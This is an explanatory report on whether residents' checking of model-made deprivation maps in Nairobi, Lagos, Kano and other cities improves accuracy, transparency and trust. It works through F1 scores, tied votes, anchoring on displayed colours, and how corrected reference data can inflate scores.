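# Community Validation of AI Judgements, and Whether Human Review Improves Accuracy, Transparency and Trust

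## What does it mean for a community to validate an automated judgement about itself?

Community validation is a procedure in which people check an automated system's conclusions about the place they live in or the group they belong to, and record their agreement or corrections. The system may be a statistical model, a program that follows fixed rules, or an AI system that learned from examples. Its conclusions, called automated judgements, can be labels on neighbourhoods, poverty scores for households, or pictures or summaries of entire groups. Governments, aid agencies and researchers use such judgements where good survey data are scarce. Supporters of community validation expect it to make the judgements more accurate, open them to inspection and give people better grounds for trusting them, though a procedure can do one of these and fail at the others.

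Maps of road access are a simple example. *Towards Modeling Road Access Deprivation in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Zhao, Alugbin et al., 2025) divides Nairobi, Lagos and Kano into 100-metre squares and rates each square's deprivation as low, medium or high. The model draws a line from the middle of every building to the nearest road that a car can use, and counts the other buildings that the line crosses. If the average count in a square exceeds one, the model rates the square's deprivation as high. Otherwise, it rates it as low if the roads are mostly paved and medium if they are mostly unpaved.

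Suppose a woman in Lagos finds her own square marked high and objects that vans stop at her door every week. Her complaint would not be unusual, since Lagos residents gave low ratings to a large share of the squares that the model had marked high. She may be right because of errors in the data. The building data sometimes split one building into several outlines, and the road data sometimes lack a street; either error inflates the count. Or she may object to the definition itself, because buildings in the way are not what she means by bad access. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish a model whose concept differs from the residents' own from a model that measures its concept badly. Better street data would correct a faulty count but would not resolve her objection to the definition.

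### Review, correction and certification

So far the woman has only reviewed the judgement: she looked at it and formed a view. The map is as it was.

When a resident corrects a square on the map, she changes the record of her opinion. *Supplementary Information for “Co-creating data ecosystems with urban informal communities”* reproduces the instructions for the IDEAMAPS platform, the website where residents checked these maps. Under these instructions, one double click on a square records agreement, and further double clicks change its class. The developers must still decide whether to overwrite the published square, repair the street data behind it, or alter the rule for the whole city. Overwriting the square helps the resident and her immediate neighbours, while altering the rule might fix many other squares but spoil some that were right.

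Certification is a community's formal statement that a judgement is fit for a stated use. The use must be specified because a map with scattered errors may be good enough for choosing which district to survey next but useless for choosing which street to pave. Certification also requires someone who is obliged to act on it. If the roads department can use a map that residents have refused to certify, their refusal is only advisory. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that participation can be reduced to consultation when people have no right to pause a system or to make its release depend on agreed tests. It proposes vouchers that would let authorised community stewards restrict or pause particular functions. The proposal is based on documents from four urban projects and has not yet been tested in a working deployment.

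### Who does the checking

The statement that "a human reviewed the output" covers at least three arrangements, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

In the most familiar form of human review, a professional such as a doctor, judge or caseworker checks an automated output before it takes effect. This is called having a human in the loop, and the European Union's AI Act requires a version of it for high-risk systems. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on this professional and leaves out the person or group affected. In community validation, the people whom the judgement is about review it instead. If the judgement is about a street, for example, residents usually know the street but lack the authority to change the decision, while a caseworker typically has that authority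 but may never have seen the street.

In the remaining arrangement, the people under study review nothing. Researchers tell members of the public that a human checked the result, then measure how that statement affects their reactions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay in a psychology magazine, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic program, but only one has doctors review the program's treatment plans. Patients may well prefer that hospital. But a doctor's approval does not by itself make the plans more accurate, and if the doctor has no authority to change them, patients who count on the doctor to do so are mistaken.

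Real projects mix these kinds of review. Researchers from the African Population and Health Research Center took deprivation maps to the Kenyan city of Kisumu in early 2026. The people they invited included academics, county and national officials, NGO staff, volunteer mappers and community representatives, as Cheruiyot, Otieno and colleagues report in *IDEAMAPS Data Ecosystem Model Validation Workshop; Kisumu City*. Such a group's judgement is partly a professional review and partly a community one. For this reason, Mushkani wants every project to record who took part as an intermediary, so that nobody mistakes a spokesperson's approval for the approval of the people affected.

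### Where the practice comes from

People were correcting outsiders' descriptions of their communities long before computers produced any. In *Participatory Mapping and Geographic Information Systems*, Chambers (2006) recalls a Sudanese village in about 1988 where a team of visiting professionals spent two days on a sketch map and then showed it to the inhabitants. "You have only one bakery on the map, but we have three," the villagers told them. Chambers had earlier spent two days trying and failing to map the wells in a South Indian village; in 1989, farmers in another Indian village plotted all of theirs in 25 minutes. Participatory mapping, in which local people make the map themselves, spread quickly after that. In Malawi, researchers used villagers' maps of their own households to check the national census and estimated a rural population of 11.5 million, compared with the official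 figure of 8.5 million.

Social scientists who work from interviews have a similar practice called member checking, in which they ask participants what is wrong with the draft findings. *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness* quotes Lincoln and Guba, who in 1985 called it the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility", but finds no consensus on how well it works. Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, ran 18 sessions with 88 people around a national park in Vietnam. They concluded that member checking was more useful for dialogue and shared understanding than for confirming that the findings were true. Of the 88 people, 52 had not taken part in the earlier rounds, so they were judging a summary of what others had told the researchers, which is close to the position of a resident looking at a city map.

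*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* warns that participants often cannot tell whether anonymised and aggregated findings are accurate, and that two conflicting opinions may both be legitimate. The warning applies more to citywide figures than to individual squares on a map. The woman in Lagos probably knows her own square better than anyone at a university does, but she has no special insight into whether the model has the right share of highly deprived squares for the whole city.

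Neither tradition settles who gets to decide after the checking. Writers on participation still turn to *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) for an answer. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens hold over the result. The right-hand column of the table below applies each rung to the deprivation map.

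| Rung | Arnstein's group | What it could look like for a deprivation map |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents commission the map and run the programme that uses it |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the votes on whether the city may use the map |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and planners settle disputed squares under rules that neither side can change alone |
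| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few residents advise; officials decide whether the advice counts |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Residents mark squares right or wrong, with no assurance that anyone will act |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The city publishes the map |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials hold meetings to improve residents' attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Residents sign their names to a finished map |

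Two of Arnstein's cases come close to validation as meant here. In Philadelphia the city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest and won a couple of weeks to read it. They then replaced the city's paternalistic description of their neighbourhood with their own account of its strengths and weaknesses, and rewrote the rules on participation, which the city adopted word for word. Their organisation also gained the power to hold back plans from the city council until the organisation had reviewed them and settled any differences, although the council kept the final veto. In Providence, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white heard a technical explanation of why four of six new playgrounds should go to the white half. They endorsed the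 plan although most of them had not understood the explanation, so their endorsement did very little to certify it.

Arnstein knew her ladder was crude, and wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder has lasted because its middle rungs are so easy to recognise. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many "participatory" AI projects on those rungs, since they run surveys or one-off consultations and create no enforceable right to influence anything. The best available inventory, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), can't be used to count them, because it included a project only if its documents showed some way for people to influence decisions. It classed only six of its 131 participatory AI projects as public consultation. People took part in evaluation in 57 of the projects and in model development in nine,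 so communities more often get to comment on a model than to help build one.

### Accuracy, and whose answers count as correct

To measure accuracy, a researcher compares the model's answers with reference data, the answers that the researcher treats as correct. Take a map of 100 squares, of which 20 are truly highly deprived. The model marks 25 squares as highly deprived and is right about 15 of them. A confusion matrix sets out every combination of the model's answer and the correct one:

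| | Model marks the square high | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly highly deprived | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not highly deprived | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are right: 15 / 25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds: 15 / 20 = 0.75. The F1 score combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

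F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

Overall accuracy, the share of all squares that the model gets right, is 85 per cent here, but a useless model that never marked any square as highly deprived would still score 80 per cent. Recall can be just as misleading. Shonowo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Geospatial Data into Planning Decisions*, tested a map of access to drinking water in Kano and found a recall of 0.99 for highly deprived squares, but an F1 score of only 0.37. Those two figures imply a precision of about 0.23, so the model found nearly all the highly deprived squares by marking far too many squares as highly deprived.

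All of these numbers depend on which squares count as "truly" highly deprived. Suppose residents look at the ten false alarms and insist that four of them are highly deprived, because the road there turns to mud for months. Precision would rise to 0.76, recall to 0.79 and F1 to 0.78, even though the model's output had not changed. Cheruiyot and colleagues describe a similar disagreement in Kisumu. The flood model there ranked knee-height water as a higher risk than ankle-height water, but people at the workshop replied that ankle-height water that stays for a long time does more harm to health than deeper water that soon drains away. Measuring the water's depth could not settle that disagreement, because somebody has to choose which harm the map should show, and the accuracy score depends on that choice.

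Residents' answers also contain errors. Zhao and colleagues built their reference data from 15,361 votes by 131 people. When several people had voted on the same square, they used the most common answer and dropped ties. When only one person had voted, they treated that vote as the consensus. In Kano, 20 people cast all the votes, and nearly all the reference answers are one person's opinion. Only 24 squares there received more than one vote, and voters disagreed on 16 of them. Voters agreed much more often in Nairobi and Lagos, and disagreements were mostly between neighbouring levels, such as low and medium.

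A test of whether residents improve a map is circular if their answers are also the reference data. Residents are then right by definition, and copying their corrections onto the map must raise its score. A fair test needs answers that were not used in the correction, whether from other residents, other squares or a survey on the ground.

### Transparency and trust

Transparency depends on who can see what. Zhao and colleagues published their code and a viewer that shows the building counts and road surfaces behind each square's classification, so a planner with some technical skill can work out why the woman's square was classed as high. The woman can see the square's colour and read a description of the classes, but it may matter more to her whether she can find out what happened to her objection. Developers also need information from residents. People at the Kisumu workshop asked for a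 comment box because developers can see from a changed colour that a resident disagrees, but not why.

Trust is a willingness to rely on something, whether or not it is trustworthy. The patients who feel safer because a powerless doctor signed the form have what In-Mind calls unwarranted trust. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is, and it can differ from one part of an output to another. On the map of 100 squares, a reader should have 60 per cent confidence in a "high" mark and about 93 per cent in the absence of one, since 70 of the 75 squares without a "high" mark are correct. A resident who believed every mark before she reviewed the map should therefore trust the "high" marks less afterwards. So if a survey finds lower trust after a validation workshop, the workshop may have succeeded, but nobody can tell without also measuring how often the map is right.

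## How do residents check a computer-made map of their own area?

The IDEAMAPS (Integrated Deprived Area Mapping System) project produced the road-access maps of Nairobi, Lagos and Kano. According to the Urban Big Data Centre's *IDEAMAPS Data Ecosystem*, the project brings together universities in Britain, Nigeria, the Netherlands and the United States and a research centre in Kenya, with money from the Gates Foundation. Its staff first ask residents what deprivation means to them. Modellers then rate every 100-metre square of the city. Participants learn to use a website and vote on the ratings, and the modellers use the combined votes to revise the model.

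### Choosing what to map

In mid-2023, interviewers held group discussions with 88 residents of the project's partner communities. According to the supplement to *Co-creating data ecosystems with urban informal communities for justice and transformation*, the residents discussed how to tell that a place is deprived, mapped the deprivation around them, and ranked its "subdomains", which are single aspects such as irregular layouts or small, crowded buildings. The researchers had chosen the subdomains beforehand, so residents had more say over the ranking than over which ones were on the list. The ranking helped to determine which models the first version of the website carried, according to IDEAMAPS's *Test of the web platform, validation activities, and summary of results*. Early the next year, residents learned to use cameras and chose captioned photographs of their surroundings for an exhibition.

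Residents and officials influenced the number of levels for road access. Zhao and colleagues chose three because people in the discussions thought that a split between deprived and not deprived hid too much variation, while a finer scale might overwhelm people without technical training. They also wanted a measure they could explain to non-experts, since people can't easily check a number they don't understand.

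### How the model rates a square

Zhao and colleagues count the buildings between a house and the road because distance in metres would be misleading. A house in a crowded settlement may be 30 metres from a road with four other houses in between, while a villa on a large plot may be further away but have its own drive. Counting buildings also requires no data on footpaths, which are often missing from maps of informal settlements.

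The definitions that users read differ slightly from what the model computes:

| Level | Definition | What the model computes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Paved roads in good condition; most buildings connect directly to a motorable road. Empty squares also count as low | No more than one building in the way on average; nearest roads mostly paved |
| Medium | Unpaved but motorable roads; most buildings connect directly | No more than one building in the way on average; nearest roads mostly unpaved |
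| High | Few motorable roads; most buildings have only a path, generally with more than one building in the way | More than one building in the way on average |

Suppose a square has ten buildings. Seven face the road, and the other three each stand behind four buildings. The average number of buildings between a building and the road is 12 / 10 = 1.2, so the model rates the square as high deprivation. A resident who has read the definitions would reject that rating, because most of the buildings have direct access. Hafner explains the averaging in *Road Access Deprivation*, a help page for the platform's users, but the explanation comes after the definitions, so a voter who stops reading there will apply a different rule from the model's. Paved roads in bad condition, such as those with potholes, cause a similar problem, because they fit neither the low definition nor the medium one, and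 the model rates them as if they were in good condition.

The road network comes from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, and the building outlines come from Google's Open Buildings. The paving data come from two earlier studies. For Kenya, a deep-learning program classified each road as paved or unpaved from satellite images. For Nigeria, another program predicted paving from 16 variables, including land cover and social and economic conditions, so a street in Lagos may count as paved partly because of the kind of area it runs through. Both studies reported F1 scores above 0.88 for their paving data, but an error in those data can still move a square from medium to low.

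### Voting on the platform

Participants first tried a prototype in January and February 2024. Staff explained the maps and demonstrated the website, then divided people by sector, with officials and residents in separate groups. In this version, people could only agree or disagree with a label. By the autumn, participants were checking a three-level map of informal building patterns. Staff were available to help, and the group discussed the map's accuracy afterwards. The platform opened to the public on 5 November 2024.

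A user picks a city and a model and sees a street map covered with coloured squares. According to the Urban Big Data Centre's *Launch of the IDEAMAPS Data Ecosystem Platform*, blue means low, orange medium and red high, and a box describes these levels. The street map underneath helps users find their way by showing clinics, water points and community centres, including some that residents mapped in earlier workshops. The instructions, in a column on the right, are to find an area she knows, explore it and consider whether the data are correct. Her first double click on a square adds a tick for agreement, and further double clicks change the colour. A counter shows how many squares she has checked out of the city's total, which is more than 110,000 in Nairobi.

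People voted on road access from May to August 2025. The voters came from two partner communities in each city, such as Korogocho and Viwandani in Nairobi, and from citywide campaigns. Zhao and colleagues also included votes that people in Lagos cast over several days after the scheduled sessions. Each person cast 117 votes on average, and each vote covered a one-hectare square, so the average voter judged more than a square kilometre. The supplement lists officials, NGO staff and researchers alongside community leaders at the citywide events, so some voters may have judged streets they knew only from work.

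### Does seeing the model's answer first favour agreement?

A resident who disagrees with the model must double-click at least twice, and the first double click records agreement until she double-clicks again. She also sees the model's answer, shown by colour, before giving her own. The extra clicks may matter little, but the colour could sway her through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees.

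An experiment with text rather than maps found a strong effect of this kind. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or affordable housing. Some workers saw only the excerpt. Others also saw labels suggested by a language model, either as a line of text or already highlighted in the form. The highlighted version is the most like a coloured square on a map. The study counted a label as correct for an excerpt if at least three of five workers chose it. Workers who saw suggestions largely accepted them, and the language model scored significantly better against their answers than against those of the unaided workers. In most comparisons, those who saw suggestions also reported more confidence and a better understanding of the communities,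 though they did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

The themes in that experiment were open to interpretation, and the workers had no connection with the speakers. A resident judging her own street has better grounds to resist a wrong suggestion. AI suggestions also seem to influence people less when the answer can be checked against the facts. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in, and had only a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more errors.

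*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) provides some evidence against a large effect. Its annotators labelled hate speech in combinations of text and images, and they agreed with each other about equally well with hints from a model (0.59) and without them (0.57), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If everyone had copied the hints, agreement should have been much higher with them. But the two conditions used different items, and the scores measure agreement among annotators, not agreement with the model.

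Showing reviewers the answer they are meant to check is a known source of error in evaluating medical tests and satellite maps. The EQUATOR Network's *Information available to performers or readers of the index test* warns that a test's measured accuracy will be too high if its result guides whoever decides the correct diagnosis, especially when the diagnosis takes subjective judgement. For land-cover maps, Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025), in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation*, advise against showing the map's labels to the people who produce the reference answers, except for some special checks. They explain that random mistakes in the reference answers usually make a map look less accurate than it is, while mistakes that match the map's own make it look more accurate. In one simulation they describe, researchers created several maps and, for each,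 a set of reference answers that shared some of its errors. Each set made its own map look the most accurate, even though the maps' true accuracies differed by up to 13 points.

IDEAMAPS voters disagreed with the model on about 21 per cent of squares in Nairobi, 22 per cent in Lagos and 37 per cent in Kano, so they were not simply approving every square. If the colours swayed them towards agreeing, the true rates of disagreement would be higher.

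A blind test would measure the effect. The platform could pick squares at random from an area a resident says she knows, show half of them in the model's colours and half in grey, and offer three equally easy buttons for low, medium and high. If residents agreed with the model on 79 per cent of the coloured squares but 72 per cent of the grey ones, seven points of the apparent accuracy would come from showing the colours. Another group of squares that kept the current double clicks would show whether the extra clicks matter too. With 1,000 squares in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points. A real trial would need more squares, because one person's votes tend to resemble each other, but the 2025 sessions show that people will cast thousands of votes.

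If the platform permanently hid the colours, residents who want to contest the map could not go straight to the squares that look wrong. It could instead ask a resident for her own rating before revealing the model's. Her rating could be used to measure accuracy, and she could still object to the model's rating after seeing it.

### How votes become reference answers

Zhao and colleagues describe the 15,361 votes as validated cells, but a square on which three people voted adds three to that total. The number of different squares is 13,416:

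| City | People | Votes | Different squares | Squares with several votes | Tied squares dropped | Squares used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 59 | 6,456 | 5,643 | 721 | 164 | 5,479 |
| Lagos | 52 | 5,586 | 4,478 | 582 | 115 | 4,363 |
| Kano | 20 | 3,319 | 3,295 | 24 | 15 | 3,280 |
| All | 131 | 15,361 | 13,416 | 1,327 | 294 | 13,122 |

Each square gets its most common answer, even without a majority, so two votes for low, one for medium and one for high make it low. Squares with tied votes are excluded, and if a square has only one vote, that vote counts as the consensus. For the project's earlier model of informal building patterns, described in *Towards an Indicator-Based Morphological Informality Model for Sub-Saharan Africa*, Hafner, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule and removed every square with contradictory votes.

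Zhao and colleagues describe the agreement between voters as strong. In Nairobi and Lagos, everybody who voted chose low on most of the squares with several votes. When people there disagreed, it was mainly over low or medium. But ties alone account for 23 per cent of the squares with several votes in Nairobi and 20 per cent in Lagos. In Kano, each of the 24 squares had exactly two votes. The two voters disagreed over medium or high on 13 squares and over low or medium on three, and both chose low on the other eight. (All 16 disagreements should have been ties, but the table shows only 15 dropped squares, which leaves one unexplained.) The 13 splits between medium and high are too few to prove much, but they suggest that people in Kano may not agree on where high deprivation begins.

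Dropping ties can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose two residents rate each of 100 squares. They agree on 80, and the model gives the same answer on 72 of those. The other 20 have a mixture of paved and unpaved streets, and one resident rates them low while the other rates them medium. Someone then visits these 20 and finds that the model was right on ten of them. The model's accuracy is 82 per cent over all 100 squares, but 90 per cent (72 out of 80) without the ties. It rises because the squares that people find hard to rate are also hard for the model. Dropping ties would lower the measured accuracy if the model did better on the disputed squares than on the rest, but that seems less likely here, since the voters and the model both had trouble telling low from medium.

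Excluding tied squares had little direct effect on measured accuracy in the three cities. Even if the model had been wrong on every tied square, its accuracy would fall only from 79.2 to 76.9 per cent in Nairobi, from 77.9 to 75.9 in Lagos and from 63.2 to 62.9 in Kano. Ties were rare mainly because about 92 per cent of the final reference answers come from one person. If a second voter had rated each of those squares, and the pairs had tied as often as voters did on squares with several votes, roughly 2,700 more squares would have been excluded. This estimate is rough because the squares with several votes were not chosen at random.

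Tyukavina and colleagues advise against excluding any uncertain cases. They describe a procedure in which several people label each place separately, then discuss only the places where they disagree until they settle on an answer. Residents at a workshop could do this for tied squares, and the discussion would also show why they disagreed. More voters also help, but less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they had all seen the same colour first.

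### How well the map matched the votes

The next table compares the model with these reference answers. The middle column, calculated from the published vote counts, gives the accuracy of a useless map that rates every square low.

| City | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of an all-low map | F1, low | F1, medium | F1, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 79.2% | 70.4% | 0.873 | 0.528 | 0.691 |
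| Lagos | 77.9% | 78.3% | 0.871 | 0.378 | 0.452 |
| Kano | 63.2% | 46.8% | 0.747 | 0.618 | 0.258 |

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 score for medium deprivation above 0.52 in Nairobi and Lagos, and a lower score in Kano. In their results table, however, Lagos has the lowest score and Kano the highest. Their discussion repeats the table's figures, so the error is probably in the abstract.

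The model's overall accuracy is about the same in Lagos as in Nairobi, but in Lagos a map that marked every square low would have been slightly more accurate. The model is still more useful, because it finds some of the deprived squares and the all-low map finds none. The model is least accurate in Kano, but its lead over the all-low map is largest there, because residents rated fewer than half of the squares low. It does worst on high deprivation. Residents divided the squares it had marked high about evenly among all three levels, so a planner in Kano who sent road builders to those squares would often send them to places that residents did not rate as highly deprived.

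These figures cover only the squares people chose to vote on, about 5 per cent of all squares in Nairobi, 2 per cent in Kano and 1.4 per cent in Lagos. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every square has a known chance of selection, because only such a sample can represent the whole map. Letting people choose squares could make the map seem worse if they look for mistakes, or better if they vote on familiar main roads or empty land. The model counts all empty squares as low, and few residents would object to that.

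### A wrong concept or a bad measurement

In Lagos, the model gave a low deprivation rating to nearly all the squares that residents had rated medium. It did the same to many such squares in Nairobi. The cause could be a wrong concept of medium deprivation or faulty data.

Some of the votes suggest that residents and the model define good access differently. In a town on the edge of Kano, residents gave worse ratings to squares further from the main road into the city. The model doesn't include that distance, because it checks only whether a building can reach some motorable road. It also leaves out rivers and steep slopes, which can cut off a house even when no other building is in the way. Paving may also be too crude a sign of a good road if residents care more about whether the road floods or whether two cars can pass.

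Faulty paving data could explain the votes equally well. In a dense part of Nairobi near the centre, the model correctly found that buildings connected directly to roads, but it appears to have treated unpaved roads as paved. Zhao and colleagues think the many squares that the model rated low and residents rated medium largely support this explanation. But the same pattern would appear if the paving data were perfect and residents used "medium" for paved roads full of potholes. The votes don't include residents' reasons, so they can't show which explanation is right.

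Visiting a sample of the disputed squares could show why residents disagree with the model. If the model records a road as paved but the visitor finds bare earth, the data are wrong. If the road is paved and residents still call the square medium, they mean something else by the word. Some disagreements will have neither cause, because voters also misjudge squares, and Zhao and colleagues accept that personal interpretations of deprivation may have affected the votes.

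If the data are faulty, the modellers should get better paving data and run the same rule again. If the concept is faulty, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding drainage, road width and surface condition, or letting communities set the threshold for adequate access. The size of the squares may need to change too. Participants at the Kisumu workshop thought the road model generally worked well, but Cheruiyot and colleagues heard there that 100-metre squares, which suit cities, can hide a great deal on their outskirts.

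The Urban Big Data Centre describes validation as a cycle in which votes lead to new versions of the models. Residents judged a first version of the road-access model in 2025. If the modellers only replace the paving data, they can test the new version against the existing votes, provided they did not use those votes to make the changes. If they redefine medium deprivation, they will need new votes, because a resident who rated her street medium for its lack of paving has not said how she would rate its drainage.

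## Do residents' corrections make the maps more accurate?

There is good evidence that residents' votes reveal errors in the maps, but much less evidence that modellers have used those votes to make the maps more accurate. This is partly because projects tend to change the model, the data and the test answers at the same time.

Copying people's corrections onto a map does little by itself to make it more accurate. In Lagos, people voted on only a small part of the road-access map by Zhao and colleagues. Overwriting every square they disputed would therefore raise the whole map's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, even if the voters were right every time. In Nairobi, where people checked a larger share of the city, the gain would be about one percentage point. For a bigger gain, the modellers would have to improve squares that nobody checked, by using the votes to identify general problems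 such as poor paving data.

### A water map that scored worse than chance

Shonowo and colleagues mapped access to drinking water in Kano and Lagos, using water points that volunteers had recorded with a phone app. Their model gives a weight of 1.0 to a fully working, improved source of drinkable water, 0.5 to other working sources and 0.2 to undrinkable ones. It then makes two calculations:

Supply ratio of a water point = its weight / number of people within an hour's walk

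Access score of a square = sum of the supply ratios of all water points within an hour's walk

Both calculations weight short walks more heavily than long ones. Without this weighting, a good tap that 500 people share has a ratio of 1.0 / 500 = 0.002, and an undrinkable well that 400 people share has a ratio of 0.2 / 400 = 0.0005. A square within reach of both gets the sum, 0.0025. The model rates roughly the worst third of each city's squares as high deprivation, the middle third as medium and the best third as low.

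Residents of one community in each city then checked the map at workshops. The model matched their answers on 26 per cent of squares in Kano and 29 per cent in Lagos. Choosing among the three levels at random would have matched about 33 per cent.

| Residents' rating | Kano, recall | Kano, F1 | Lagos, recall | Lagos, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
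| High | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The model made opposite errors in the Kano and Lagos communities. In Kano, the published scores imply that it rated about half or more of the checked squares as highly deprived, while residents gave fewer than a quarter that rating. In Lagos, residents rated more than a third of the squares as highly deprived, and the model identified about one in a hundred of those. A water agency that trusted the map would spend money on less deprived squares in Kano and miss the most deprived squares in Lagos. Residents saw the model's colours before they voted, which should have favoured agreement, so the voting procedure is unlikely to explain the model's low scores.

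This is partly because the workshop asked about more than the model measures. Residents judged whether the map matched their experience of getting water, including how reliable the supply was. The model leaves out seasonal reliability, queueing time and price, because the volunteers had recorded only whether the water was free. These omissions make water look easier to get than it is, which could explain the missed squares in Lagos. They do not explain Kano well, because the model exaggerated deprivation there. People in Kano may use vendors or other sources that the volunteers did not record, but the votes cannot confirm that.

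The equal thirds also distort the score. The model has to rate about a third of each city as highly deprived, whether nearly everyone there has good water or hardly anyone does. If residents would rate 60 of a city's 300 squares low, 180 medium and 60 high, and the model ranked all 300 in the right order, it would still put 100 squares at each level. Its ratings would differ from residents' on 80 squares, and it would score 73 per cent. The mismatch can be much worse within a single community, because nearly all its squares may fall into the same third of the city's ranking. Shonowo and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs slightly after consulting local people, but kept the overall split.

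Some of the errors may therefore come from the cut-offs, which are easy to change, rather than from the ranking. Shonowo and colleagues have since used the votes to adjust the cut-offs and the weights, and plan to publish the results. Because they fitted the new version to these votes, it needs to be tested on votes from other communities.

Faulty records are simpler to correct. Participants at the Kisumu workshop told Cheruiyot and colleagues that some health facilities do not consistently offer the services that Kenya's national register lists for them. A map based on the register could therefore show maternity care close to women who cannot get it. Visiting the facilities would show which entries are wrong.

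### The informality model and its revision

IDEAMAPS has revised one model after residents checked it. The first version, by Hafner and colleagues, uses two signs of unplanned building, which are small, dense structures and an irregular layout. For each sign, a program sorted the city's squares into ten groups with similar buildings, and modellers with local knowledge picked the group in which the sign was present. A square is rated low if it has neither sign, medium if it has one, and high if it has both.

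The model matched residents' votes on 48 per cent of 198 test squares in Nairobi and 60 per cent of 199 in Lagos. This was only slightly better than giving every square in a city the same rating, which would have matched 42 per cent of votes in Nairobi (all rated high) and 55 per cent in Lagos (all rated medium).

The model's errors in Nairobi were more informative than its score because most of them were underestimates of informality. Of the 58 squares that residents rated medium, the model rated 42 low and, as its F1 score of 0.06 for that category implies, got only two right. It also gave a low rating to 39 of the 84 squares that residents rated high. Those two mistakes make up 81 of the 102 errors, so the modellers could learn from the votes that the model needed to recognise informality more readily.

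The *Supplementary Information* to the project's main paper reports that version 2 made more correct classifications than version 1 at every level in every city, except low informality in Nairobi. One would expect that exception from a model that has become more likely to mark squares as informal. The main paper, *Co-creating data ecosystems with urban informal communities for justice and transformation*, concludes that community involvement can "systematically enhance urban models".

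The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. People voted on version 1 in October 2024 and on version 2 between May and August 2025, when professionals as well as residents took part. If each version's score comes from its own votes, the squares and the voters differ, and a larger number of correct answers may only mean that people checked more squares. For example, a model that is right on 50 of 100 squares and later on 400 of 1,000 has eight times as many correct answers, but its accuracy has fallen from 50% to 40%. If both scores come from the 2025 votes, the squares are the same, but the voters saw version 2's colours, which would favour version 2.

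Even if the maps became more accurate, residents' corrections might not be the only cause. Hafner and colleagues planned to bring medium informality closer to residents' views, but they also planned to switch to newer building data. To separate the effects of these changes, somebody would have to run the old rules on the new data.

### IDEAtlas, a network that learns from corrected examples

IDEAtlas, a project led by the University of Twente and funded by the European Space Agency, uses corrections more directly. The modellers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on satellite images and a map of known settlements. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output resembles the map, so a correction to the map can change the output anywhere in the city.

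The network is small, with about 33,000 of these numbers, according to *User- and Data-Centric GeoAI for Scalable Mapping of Deprived Urban Areas* (Kuffer, Tareke and colleagues, 2026). The network combines free radar and optical images with other data, such as building density, to produce a map of deprived areas and a severity score from 0 to 1. Users of the project's website can redraw settlement boundaries and correct wrong classifications, and the modellers use these changes in further training.

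Tareke, Silva Filho and colleagues describe two rounds of reference data in *Innovative Data Solutions for Inclusive Cities*. The first came from the cities and typically had gaps or inconsistencies, or gave figures only for whole administrative districts. The second came from workshops where people reviewed the network's early maps, marked more settlements and checked its predictions. F1 scores rose in Mumbai, Medellín, Salvador and Mexico City. They rose by less in Jakarta and Lagos, where the buildings are harder to classify and the reference data were inconsistent.

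F1 scores across eight cities ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. The list of cities for this range includes Accra instead of Lagos, although the text later discusses Lagos's results. In Nairobi and Medellín, where scores reached 0.79, Tareke and colleagues credit much of the improvement to combining satellite images with data on building density, which is a change to the model's inputs and doesn't involve residents' corrections.

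The scores are also weighted averages, in which each class usually counts in proportion to its size. Most of a city is not deprived, so the average can be high even when the model classifies deprived areas poorly. In the 100-square example at the start of this report, the F1 score is 0.67 for highly deprived squares and 0.90 for the rest, which gives a weighted average of 0.86. A planner looking for deprived squares would trust the map too much if they relied on that average.

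Kuffer and colleagues report a gain of up to 13 per cent from users' corrections. Starting from an F1 score of 0.65, that could be a rise to 0.73 if the increase is relative, or to 0.78 if it is in percentage points. Because the figure is a maximum, it describes the best city rather than the typical one.

### When the test answers change too

A map's score can rise after residents' corrections even if the map has hardly changed. Suppose a city has 30 squares with informal settlements, but its official list contains only 20. A model trained on the list marks 28 squares: 18 of the listed ones, eight of the ten missing ones, and two with no settlement. Residents then add the ten missing squares to the list. After retraining, the model marks one more of those ten, and the map is otherwise the same.

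| | F1 on the old list | F1 on the corrected list |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Retrained model | 0.73 | 0.92 |

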